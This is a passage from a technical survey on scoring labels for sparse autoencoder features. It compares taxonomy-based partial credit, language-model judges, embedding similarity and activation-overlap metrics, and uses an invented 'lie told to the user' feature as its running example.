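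Labels that contain "or", "and" or commas may name several concepts. "Jazz musicians and concerts" names two, while "lasting, enduring, eternal states" describes one concept in three ways. The scorer has to decide whether a label names one concept or several and, if several, needs a rule for combining their scores.

Some labels have no useful place in WordNet. The table shows where four labels might go and, for each, a different label that would go in the same place. "Gu- prefix" is a real label, which Meng and colleagues' system gave to a feature that is active at the start of words such as "guarana" and "gucci".

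| Label | Nearest entry | Another label with the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | lie | lie told to a rival |
| gu- prefix | prefix | un- prefix |
| sarcastic tone | tone | friendly tone |
| token just before a closing parenthesis | token | token at the start of a line |

The scorer could count such labels as wrong, but that would penalize good descriptions of syntax or tone. Adding a branch for linguistic form would cover many of them, but someone would have to design it with little guidance from WordNet. Otherwise, the scorer can leave these labels out and report how many it excluded. Without that count, a labeling method could raise its average by producing unplaceable labels in uncertain cases. Gaps in WordNet, such as the one La Rosa and Gilpin found between "cushion" and "pillow", also affect some ordinary nouns.

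### How well automatic placement works

Placing labels by hand is too slow for a large SAE. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, automated it for a similar problem. They asked models to name what a photograph shows, and a model might answer "I see a conifer" when the correct label is "Norway spruce". Their best method works as follows:

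1. Convert the answer to lower case and remove the punctuation. Rank all entries in the taxonomy by their similarity to the answer, using CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in the same space.
2. If the answer contains the name of one of the ten highest-ranked entries, choose that entry. If not, look for the name of any other entry.
3. If the answer contains no complete name, look for partial overlaps, starting with the longest.
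4. If that fails too and the highest-ranked entries have similar scores, choose the most specific concept that covers at least four of the top ten.
5. Otherwise, choose the highest-ranked entry.

To test the method, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers by hand in a taxonomy of 10,000 species. The method chose the right entry for 47.1% of them, compared with 30.3% for the CLIP ranking alone. Most of its errors were fairly close, with an average hierarchical F1 of 0.80 between the chosen entry and the right one. That average is somewhat inflated because Snæbjarnarson and colleagues count the root as a shared ancestor.

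Errors of this size could hide the differences a score is meant to measure. In the invented tree, with the root counted in the same way, the vague label "intentional untruth" scores 0.86 for the lie feature and the wrong label "fiction" scores 0.75. That gap of 0.11 is about half the average loss per placement. Species should also be an easy case, since biologists have already named and arranged them.

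The method also always returns an entry, so it would assign a misleading one to a feature label that describes a syntax pattern instead of leaving the label out. And it ignores negation when it looks for names, so it could put "statements that are not lies" under "lie".

Even with imperfect placement, hierarchical scoring changed which models ranked highest. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues report that LLaVA came last on exact matching for species but did well on hierarchical F1, because its answers were often vague but seldom on the wrong branch of the taxonomy. GPT-4 came first on exact matching but not on hierarchical F1, because its answers were more specific and more often wrong.

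### Limiting credit for distant words

Research on answering questions about images offers a way to keep partial credit under control. Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, collected 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of rooms. They wanted to give some credit for "carton" when the expected answer was "box", and these two have a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.94. But "stove" and "fire extinguisher" also score 0.82. They judged that precise answers needed about 0.9, and cut any lower similarity to a tenth of its value:

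$$W_t(p,r) = \begin{cases} \text{WP}(p,r) & \text{if } \text{WP}(p,r) \geq t \\ 0.1\,\text{WP}(p,r) & \text{if } \text{WP}(p,r) < t \end{cases}$$

With $t = 0.9$, the credit for "stove" falls to 0.082. An answer can also name several objects, so they treat the proposed answer as a set $P$ and the reference as a set $R$:

$$\text{WUPS}(P,R) = \min\left\{\prod_{p\in P}\max_{r\in R} W_t(p,r),\ \prod_{r\in R}\max_{p\in P} W_t(p,r)\right\}$$

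WUPS stands for "Wu–Palmer set". The first product falls if the answer includes something wrong, and the second falls if it leaves something out.

The table shows how the threshold affects the scores of one version of their system and of people who answered the same questions. A threshold of 0 leaves every similarity unchanged.

| | Exact match | WUPS, threshold 0.9 | WUPS, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
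| System | 7.86% | 11.86% | 38.79% |
| People | 50.20% | 50.82% | 67.27% |

The system's score was 16% of the human score on exact matching but 58% on WUPS without a threshold. Most of the added credit came from answers with a similarity below 0.9, so Malinowski and Fritz had good reason to limit it.

However, the right threshold depends on the taxonomy. *Tutorial on Answering Questions about Images with Deep Learning* (2016) says the threshold is chosen by hand and that many indoor objects sit at similar levels of the hierarchy. No near miss in the invented tree reaches 0.9, so WUPS would differ little from exact matching there. In a deeper taxonomy, one extra level can multiply the credit by about ten. Siblings at depth 9 have a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.89, which WUPS cuts to 0.089, while siblings at depth 10 have a similarity of exactly 0.90, which WUPS leaves unchanged.

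WUPS is also strict about "or" labels. For the lie feature, "lie told to the user or fiction" scores 0.67 without a threshold, the same as "fiction" alone. The correct half adds nothing to the score, even though it would let an auditor find the feature by searching for "lie".

Researchers still use the 0.9 threshold, for example in *Towards Fine-Grained Video Question Answering* (2025). But the survey *Visual question answering* (2025) objects that completely different answers can have a high Wu–Palmer similarity, such as 0.8667 for "dog" and "cat", and that WUPS only suits one-word answers. The threshold cuts the credit for "dog" and "cat" to 0.087, which deals with the first objection in this case. The second objection is more serious for feature labels, because few of them are single words.

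### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two phrases without placing either of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to label SAE features, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the results with the labels on Neuronpedia. This judge grades each pair from 1 to 5, which corresponds to credit between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. Its instructions include five examples, shown here without openings such as "mentions of":

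| Proposed label | Reference label | Grade | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking recipes | financial transactions | 1 | 0 |
| dogs and cats | farm animals | 2 | 0.25 |
| sunny weather and rain | climate conditions | 3 | 0.50 |
| jazz musicians and concerts | music | 4 | 0.75 |
| Shakespeare's plays | works by Shakespeare | 5 | 1 |

Under the instructions, a 5 means the same or highly similar, and a judge unsure between 4 and 5 should choose 5, so labels on that borderline get full credit. The examples give little guidance about which differences matter. "Jazz musicians and concerts" and "Shakespeare's plays" are both too narrow, but only the first loses credit. No example has a label that is too broad or means the opposite of the reference.

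The example closest to labeling a lie feature "fiction" is "dogs and cats" for "farm animals", which suggests a credit of 0.25. But a judge could reasonably call lies and fiction "somewhat related", the description for a rating of 3, and give 0.50. Wu–Palmer similarity gives 0.67.

Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement between the judge and a human, a figure that includes partial credit for near agreement. One annotator looked at 100 comparisons, each with two proposed labels and their references, and said which proposed label was better or that they were equally good. The annotator and the judge agreed exactly on 64 comparisons and preferred opposite labels in only three. The 81.25% figure counts a difference of 0.25 points as 0.75 correct and a difference of 0.5 as half correct.

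This is reasonable evidence that the judge can rank labels, but much weaker evidence about its grades. A judge that gave every label below the maximum an extra 0.25 would rank most pairs the same way but report a higher average. Li and colleagues used preferences instead of grades because people and the judge might have different baselines, but a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret an average. Labels from one of their trained models averaged 76 out of 100, while copying the label of the most similar training feature already earned 58.5.

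They also read 100 labels that the judge had scored zero. They attributed only about 27% of these zeros to mistakes by the trained model, 43.5% to poor reference labels, 11% to errors by the judge, and 18% to features that are active too rarely to describe well. In one case of a poor reference label, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but the reference described technical terms related to computation. The trained model's label described comparisons and contrasts, which was a good description, but it scored zero because it didn't match the reference.

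Li and colleagues conclude that automated scores may underestimate their model. But they looked for mistakes only among labels that got no credit, so they could not have found near misses that got too much credit. An audit of the judge should also include a sample of labels scored 4 or 5.

### Strict and lenient judges

Meng and colleagues use a language model to judge labels in two different ways. When they choose which Neuronpedia labels are good enough to serve as references, the judge reads each label together with up to 12 texts that activate the feature. It grades the label's specificity from 1 to 5:

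- 5 for a precise and nearly complete description
- 4 for a clear description that is slightly too broad
- 3 for a useful but moderately broad one
- 2 for a vague umbrella term
- 1 for an unusably broad label or a list of unrelated things

Labels like "sentence endings" score at most 2 unless the marked tokens share a much more concrete role that the label names. Comma-separated lists are acceptable only if the terms describe a single property. The judge also checks how consistent the activating texts are and how many of them the label fits. For the strictest test sets, a label must score 5 for both specificity and consistency and fit at least 87.5% of the texts.

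The judge is far more lenient when it compares a new label with one of these references. It answers yes if the two are synonyms, if they overlap strongly, if they have a strong direct association, or if one is a subset or superset of the other. Under a literal reading, "communication" would match "lie told to the user", because it covers all such lies. "Lie detector" might also match, because it is associated with lying. The agreement of 52% to 81% between the new labels and Neuronpedia's was measured with this rule, so it can include labels that would have failed the specificity test.

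The strict rubric would be more useful for grading near misses, and it doesn't need a reference label. But it measures breadth separately from correctness. "Fiction" is fairly specific, so to catch the error, the judge would have to notice from the texts that the feature is active on lies. The judge may miss this if all the texts come from made-up scenarios.

### Judging against human explanations

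References written by people would avoid some of the errors in machine-written ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and wrote an explanation of its function. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the human explanations published for the same task. The agent seemed to do well, but the researchers found several problems when they looked more closely.

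Some of the human explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one head as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could have lost credit for doing so.

The agent may also have known some of the answers. When asked, Claude could list the heads in one well-known published analysis and what each did, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it. Haklay and colleagues then mixed shuffled data into the agent's experimental results for this task. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled part exceeded about 70%, then fell sharply. They conclude that memory can't fully explain the agent's performance, though it may have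 helped when less of the data was shuffled.

Comparing only the final explanations also gives no credit for good research. The agent tested its hypotheses on new examples but scored about the same as a model that read a fixed set of results and answered once.

Two of these problems apply to feature labels. A person's label can be a near miss, especially if they only saw the strongest activations. Neuronpedia's labels are also public, so they could have been in the training data of an explainer or a judge. Separately, GPT-5 had to choose among only two to seven human explanations per task, and a vague explanation can be the best match among so few and still be a poor label.

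### Embeddings and similarity matrices

Comparing text embeddings takes less work. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested whether such scores follow a taxonomy. They drew 100,000 pairs of names, each made up of an entry at the bottom of a taxonomy and another up to seven links away, and checked whether text similarity ranked the pairs in the same order as hierarchical precision. For hierarchical recall, they used only pairs in which the second entry was an ancestor of the first.

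The table shows some results as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE counts overlapping words, and Sentence-BERT is an embedding model. The general taxonomy comes from Wikidata and covers things like food, sports and landmarks.

| Measure | Precision, species | Precision, general | Recall, species | Recall, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
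| Sentence-BERT | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| CLIP, text to text | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

None of these measures follows the taxonomies closely. Word overlap did surprisingly well for species, probably because names often contain the broader term, as "gray seal" contains "seal". But it would mislead a scorer comparing "lie detector" with "lie". The embedding model did better on the general taxonomy, which is closer to the vocabulary of feature labels, but even there it only weakly indicated whether a label was outside the correct branch.

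An embedding score can't replace a taxonomic one if the two correlate poorly. That doesn't prove the embeddings are wrong, since the taxonomy might be the worse guide to meaning. A single similarity score also can't show whether a label is too broad, too narrow or on another branch of the taxonomy.

Semantic F1 makes the similarities explicit. Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic F1 Scores*, designed it for tasks such as recognizing emotions, where "anger" and "disgust" are close but don't fit neatly into a tree. It needs a matrix $S$ with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of labels. Each concept in one set is matched with the most similar concept in the other:

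$$\text{Match}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B} S_{a,b}$$

Precision is $\text{Match}(P,R)$, recall is $\text{Match}(R,P)$, and Semantic F1 is their harmonic mean. If the matrix has 1 for identical labels and 0 for all other pairs, Semantic F1 equals ordinary F1.

Semantic F1 penalizes "or" labels much less than WUPS does, because it averages similarity scores and WUPS multiplies them. If the matrix contains the Wu–Palmer scores from the invented tree, "lie told to the user or fiction" has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.91 under Semantic F1 and 0.67 under WUPS. Averaging gives credit for the correct half, but it also rewards guessing. A label that lists "lie told to the user", "fiction", "honest mistake" and "news report" scores 0.68 under Semantic F1 and zero under WUPS. That 0.68 is slightly more than "fiction" alone scores, although the list covers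 most of the tree.

If each feature has only one proposed label and one reference label, and the matrix is symmetric, precision and recall both equal the matrix entry for that pair. The hard part is filling in the matrix. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge, embeddings or correlations between labels, but warn that correlations can reflect association instead of similarity. For example, secrecy and lying often occur together, so correlations could make them look interchangeable. They also recommend asking the people who will use the scores to rate similarity, who here would be auditors. But 1,000 labels make 499,500 pairs, which is too many to rate by hand.

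The similarity matrix needn't be perfect. In a test with 24 artificial labels, Chochlakis and colleagues mixed random noise into it. Even with 80% noise, Semantic F1 separated mild errors from severe ones about as well as ordinary F1 did. It could no longer separate them when the matrix was completely shuffled.

Their strongest argument for partial credit comes from a practical test. Six language models labeled the emotions in conversations where one person asks another to donate to charity, and a simple classifier used those labels to predict the outcome. With one set of emotions, the models' Semantic F1 on a separate emotion test was almost perfectly correlated with how useful their labels were for this prediction, while ordinary F1 was not correlated with it. Six models is a small sample, but the result makes sense because confusing two similar emotions may not change the prediction. The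 argument applies to feature labels only if a near miss leads an auditor to the same decision as the correct label. For example, the label "deceiving the user" would probably lead to the same decision, but "fiction" might not.

### Repeating and checking a score

A score based on placement is easy to repeat once the scorer publishes the taxonomy and the position of every label. Two people might place the same label differently, so they should place a sample independently and report how often they agree. Scores based on embeddings or similarity matrices are also repeatable if the researchers release the model or the matrix. Whether a language-model judge's scores are repeatable depends on the model. Meng and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own machines with random sampling turned off. Li and colleagues used a commercial model, which its provider could change or withdraw.

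Judges and embeddings cover the most labels, since they can grade "gu- prefix" or "sarcastic tone" as readily as "dog". Semantic F1 covers only the labels in its matrix. Placement covers the fewest, and the labels it leaves out are most likely to be for features that track syntax or style, so an average over the remaining labels is weak evidence about those features.

Placement is the easiest method to inspect. If "fiction" gets 0.67 for the lie feature, anyone can see that the two labels share "intentional untruth" and argue about whether they should. A similarity matrix shows which entry produced the score but not why the entry has that value, and an embedding score comes with no explanation.

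Li and colleagues' judge returns only a number, and the one that Meng and colleagues use to compare labels returns only yes or no. It is easy to ask a judge for a reason too, as one stage of Meng and colleagues' filtering does, but the stated reason may not be what determined the grade. Li and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations often sound plausible without reflecting how the models reached their decisions.

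## Can activations show how wrong a label is?

All the methods above give partial credit by comparing the proposed label with a reference label. The alternative is to compare the inputs the label covers with the inputs that activate the feature. If a label is too broad or too narrow, this comparison shows how much it wrongly includes or leaves out. But any label that shares no inputs with the feature scores zero, so the comparison can't show whether "fiction" is a milder mistake than "news report".

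### Recall, precision and overlap

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the feature, and $L$ the set of inputs to which the label applies. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap L|}{|A\cup L|}$$

Recall is the share of activating inputs that the label covers. Precision is the share of the inputs the label covers that activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) falls if the label covers too much or too little. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

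Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with their "pets" neuron and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives one to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet".

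Researchers often check a label by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits. This check measures only recall, so an overly broad label such as "animal" would pass. Some papers call the same quantity precision because they treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, rather than the label as a predictor of the neuron.

Hierarchical precision and recall, which compare sets of ancestors, also move in the opposite direction to precision and recall on activations. A broad label implies little, which tends to raise its hierarchical precision, but it covers many inputs, which tends to lower its precision on activations. "Animal" has a hierarchical precision of 1 for this neuron, because everything it implies about pets is true. Its precision on activations is only 0.50, because half of the animals don't activate the neuron.

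### Halving and doubling a label

Papers on feature labels use many different metrics, often without explaining why. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them with two sanity checks. Both start with the inputs that fit the correct label marked. The missing labels test unmarks a random half of these inputs to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks other inputs at random until the total doubles, to imitate a label that is too broad. In both tests, a metric should score the altered label lower than the correct one.

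They ran the tests in eight settings. Six used image models that recognize objects, places or birds, and two used versions of GPT-2. The units included output neurons, hidden neurons, neurons trained to represent a given concept, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale for over 90% of neurons in every test.

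Five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The table shows how often the score fell for these and some of the other metrics, averaged over the eight settings.

| Metric | Fell after halving | Fell after doubling | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
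| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

AUC is the probability that the label ranks a random activating input above a random inactive one. Like accuracy, it works poorly for rare concepts. Accuracy counts as correct every input that neither fits the label nor activates the feature, and for a rare feature that is nearly all of them. If a neuron matches its label perfectly and is active on one input in 10,000, broadening the label to fit twice as many inputs lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This is a serious weakness for SAE features, which are usually rare.

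The last row of the table shows that a good metric can fail because of how researchers choose the inputs. In top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used to score its labels for GPT-2 neurons, half the inputs are among those that activate the neuron most and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 of each. Inputs that a broad label wrongly covers seldom turn up among so few random ones, so the score is close to a measure of recall. Researchers can oversample strong activations if they then weight the inputs to correct for it.

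Random halves and doubles aren't real concepts, so the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with categories from WordNet. They used the smallest WordNet category above each of 1,000 output categories as the broad label, and the largest subcategory of each of 400 broader categories as the narrow one. The same five metrics passed. IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons with the broad label and 91.6% with the narrow one. The researchers call the results essentially identical to those with random sets, but the results for some of the metrics that failed were quite different. AUC fell for 52% of neurons with real broader categories, compared with 17% with random ones, probably because a real category often covers far more than twice as many images.

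Neither test replaces the correct label with a sibling, but a further experiment comes closer. The researchers used each metric to score every pairing of an output neuron with a candidate label, then measured how well the metric ranked correct pairs above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Recall got 0.999 when the candidates were ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but only 0.08 after the researchers added broader categories and neurons to match them. With those additions, IoU got 0.88 and correlation 0.94. Recall was good for ruling out another category at the same level, but not a broader category that contained the right one.

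Correlation did best on average across such experiments, perhaps because it uses the strength of each activation. IoU needs a threshold above which the feature counts as active, and no single threshold works for every neuron. Cosine similarity came second, but adding the same constant to every activation made it almost useless.

### Overlap on the invented tree

Suppose the feature in the invented tree is active on every lie told to the user and on nothing else. The table shows how each label would score.

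| Proposed label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lie told to the user about a price | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| intentional untruth | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| untruth | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| communication | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| fiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| honest mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| news report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Fiction" has an IoU of 0 because siblings in this tree share no inputs. The taxonomic scores rank it above "untruth", giving it 0.67 on Wu–Palmer and 0.60 on Lin, while "untruth" gets 0.50 on both. IoU ranks both "untruth" and "communication" above "fiction", even though "communication" is true of every feature.

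For labels that are too broad or too narrow, however, IoU agrees with information content (IC). One of the two sets of inputs then lies inside the other, so IoU is the smaller probability divided by the larger:

$$\text{IoU} = 2^{-|\text{IC}(r)-\text{IC}(p)|} = 2^{-\text{JC}(p,r)}$$

"Intentional untruth" is 3 bits from the reference label, and its IoU is $2^{-3}$, or 0.125. So if the feature matches its reference label exactly, IoU and Jiang–Conrath distance rank labels on the same branch as the reference identically. The rankings differ only for labels on another branch. "Fiction" and "untruth" are both 4 bits away by Jiang–Conrath distance, but "untruth" has a small IoU and "fiction" has an IoU of zero.

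The scores differ because IoU measures how well someone could predict the feature's activations from the label, while a taxonomic score measures how much of the label's meaning is right. "Fiction" correctly suggests that the feature has to do with deliberate departures from the truth, but anyone who used it to predict activations would be wrong every time. An auditor who wants to know when the feature is active should care more about the wrong predictions than the partly correct meaning.

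An IoU of zero doesn't show how bad a mistake is, since "fiction" and "news report" both get that score. Correlation doesn't help much either, because its differences reflect how common each label is, not how close it is in meaning to the correct one. It is about −0.03 for "fiction" and −0.05 for both "honest mistake" and "news report".

Real features are less tidy. A lie feature might respond weakly to fiction, in which case correlation, or IoU with a low threshold, could give the label "fiction" some credit. That credit would be based on the network's behavior, whereas Wu–Palmer bases credit on where someone placed the two concepts in a tree.

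Even the best available labels can have a very low IoU, so IoU values also need a point of comparison. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searched for the best single-concept label for each neuron in an image network and got an average IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average only to 0.099. The IoU of 0.06 that "untruth" gets in the tree would therefore be about average for the best single-concept labels in that network.

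Comparing inputs has the big advantage of needing no reference label. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that most neurons have a single correct label in words, because some respond to several unrelated concepts and others to visual patterns without a name. Activations could also show that "forever" is a better label than Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

### Random negatives miss near misses

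A test can't cover every possible input, so it needs a sample of inputs that leave the feature inactive, called negatives. Random negatives rarely expose a near miss. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five of them random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five does. If none does, the label can get a perfect score even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

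The invented tree has the same problem even though its concepts are much more common. If the proposed label is "intentional untruth" and the test uses five random texts, there is a 56% chance that none of them is an intentional untruth of the wrong kind, in which case the test can't distinguish the label from the correct one.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" got a high score. According to the paper, such failures become more severe as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

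To find out how common these errors were, Huang and colleagues tested 300 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covers and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they collected text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. The original scores were almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1), though they were all within a narrow range.

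*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* uses siblings as negatives for this reason. In its example of a golden retriever neuron, the wrong label "pembroke" would probably do well against animals other than dogs, because the neuron is likely to respond more to any dog than to a bird. The method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for a hypernym of the proposed label, then for five other concepts with the same hypernym.
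2. Have the model write captions that contain the proposed concept but not the sibling, and the reverse.
3. Generate 50 images of the concept, $E^+$, and 50 images of its siblings, $E^-$.
4. Compare every image of the concept with every image of a sibling, and count how often the concept activates the neuron more:

$$s = \frac{1}{|E^+|\,|E^-|}\sum_{x\in E^+}\sum_{y\in E^-}\mathbf{1}[f(x)>f(y)]$$

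where $f$ is the neuron's activation.

Suppose the lie feature's activation is 10 on lies told to the user, 2 on fiction and 0 on everything else. The label "fiction" scores 0.98 if the negatives are random texts other than fiction, because only one in 60 of them is a lie told to the user. The label scores 0 if all the negatives are lies told to the user.

However, this works only if the language model generates the right siblings. For "fiction", it might choose "literature" as the hypernym and then offer "poetry" and "biography". None of the negatives would contain lies to a user, so the label would still look good. The method therefore still depends on a taxonomy, but one that the language model generates as needed. The paper uses this instead of WordNet because WordNet has no entries for phrases such as "red sedans". It also reports that the model sometimes picks a hypernym that is too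 broad, such as "cars" for "red sedans", or a sibling that overlaps with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines".

Sibling negatives are probably less effective at exposing labels that are too broad. The same paper's labeling method gave the label "sharks" to three output neurons, one each for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads. If all three neurons respond more to any shark than to a ray, all three labels would score well with rays as the negatives, and the comparison wouldn't reveal each neuron's preference for one species.

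Negatives can also come from the network itself. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand and found that 101 were labeled "plural nouns". The researchers' notes show that some of these were active mainly in particular contexts, such as algebra or scientific writing. Scores that test each feature separately can't reveal that features share a label, because they don't test whether the label distinguishes one feature from another.

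McCann proposes comparing the labeled feature with the features that are active on the most similar texts. For each pair, the method collects texts that activate only one of the two features, and a judge uses the label to decide which texts activate the labeled feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge is right about half the time. If the network had one feature for lies to the user and another for fiction, labeling the first one "fiction" would lead the judge to choose the wrong text almost every time. The test would catch this error without a taxonomy, but only if the network has a separate fiction feature similar enough to be selected for comparison. McCann has not tried the method with a judge, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary test.

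*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* takes a similar approach with sentences. It looks for negatives that closely resemble the relevant text, to expose labels that are too broad.

### Scores that favor broad or narrow labels

Many papers score SAE labels with detection, fuzzing or generation. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which texts in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the model judges whether the label describes them. In generation, a model writes new texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do.

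Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, used detection, fuzzing and generation to evaluate labels written in a structured language. They explain that detection and fuzzing are similar to recall, so a slightly broad label can still score well. Generation is similar to precision, so a slightly narrow label can still score well on it.

The invented tree shows how large these effects can be. The table assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, the negatives are random inactive texts, and the generated texts are as varied as the tree. The detection score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two accuracies, one on activating texts and one on inactive texts. A label that applies to everything scores 0.50.

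| Proposed label | IoU | Detection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lie told to the user about a price | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 |
| intentional untruth | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| untruth | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| fiction | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

The label "untruth" scores 0.88 on detection, although only one untruth in 16 activates the feature. A label that misses three quarters of the lies gets a perfect score on generation. The label "fiction" fails both tests here, but only because the feature never activates on fiction.

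Oikarinen and colleagues give another reason why tests with generated inputs favor narrow labels. These tests usually treat every input from an ordinary dataset as a negative, even if it fits the label. Researchers therefore need metrics that ignore these missed positives, but such metrics also ignore what a narrow label leaves out. One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

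### Dependence on the inputs and the scorer

Someone who prefers taxonomic scores could reply that activation scores are no more objective. A Wu–Palmer score depends on the tree, but anyone using the same tree will get the same score. An activation score can change depending on which texts are tested and who decides which of them fit the label.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" will get a perfect score even though it is too broad. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

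The choice of texts would also affect how labels for the lie feature score. In the tree, one in eight intentional untruths is a lie told to the user. In transcripts chosen for deception, the share might be one in two, which would raise the IoU of "intentional untruth" from 0.125 to 0.5.

Scores can also change when researchers draw a new sample of activating examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, and considered anything below 0.5 poor. For detection, the share was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other when they redrew the activating examples, but 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the labels. For fuzzing, the share was poor even when they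 reworded the labels, at 0.24 and 0.27.

Most of this instability isn't visible in the averages. In the smaller model, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, although the scores of individual features changed a lot. Some features may behave differently in computer code than on Wikipedia, but that can't explain changes between random samples of the same text. A fair comparison of two labels for one feature should therefore use the same inputs for both, and preferably several samples.

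Human scorers also make errors. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time when they judged whether a picture showed a simple concept such as a lizard. For a rare concept, this produces more false positives than true positives. If a scorer made random errors at that rate on the invented tree, the IoU of the correct label would fall from 1 to 0.09. "Intentional untruth" would get 0.06 and "fiction" 0.01. The labels would still rank in the same order, but a small sample might not show it.

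Asking several people about each input reduces the errors but costs more. The same study estimates that having three people check every input in its dataset would cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. The researchers cut this cost by a factor of about 150 by choosing the most informative inputs and taking the error rate into account when combining ratings.

Systematic errors are harder to fix because more ratings don't average them out. Many labels are ambiguous, and Huang and colleagues note that even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 count. "Fiction" is much less clear, because a scorer has to decide whether an excuse that a chatbot made up is fiction or a lie. If the scorer counts every intentional untruth as fiction, "fiction" gets an IoU of 0.125, the same as "intentional untruth".

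## Do learned features follow human taxonomies?

A taxonomic score measures the distance between two positions in a tree of human concepts, so it assumes that the feature has a position in that tree. The lie feature in the invented tree has one by construction, but a learned feature may not, because SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not use human categories.

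### Splitting and absorption

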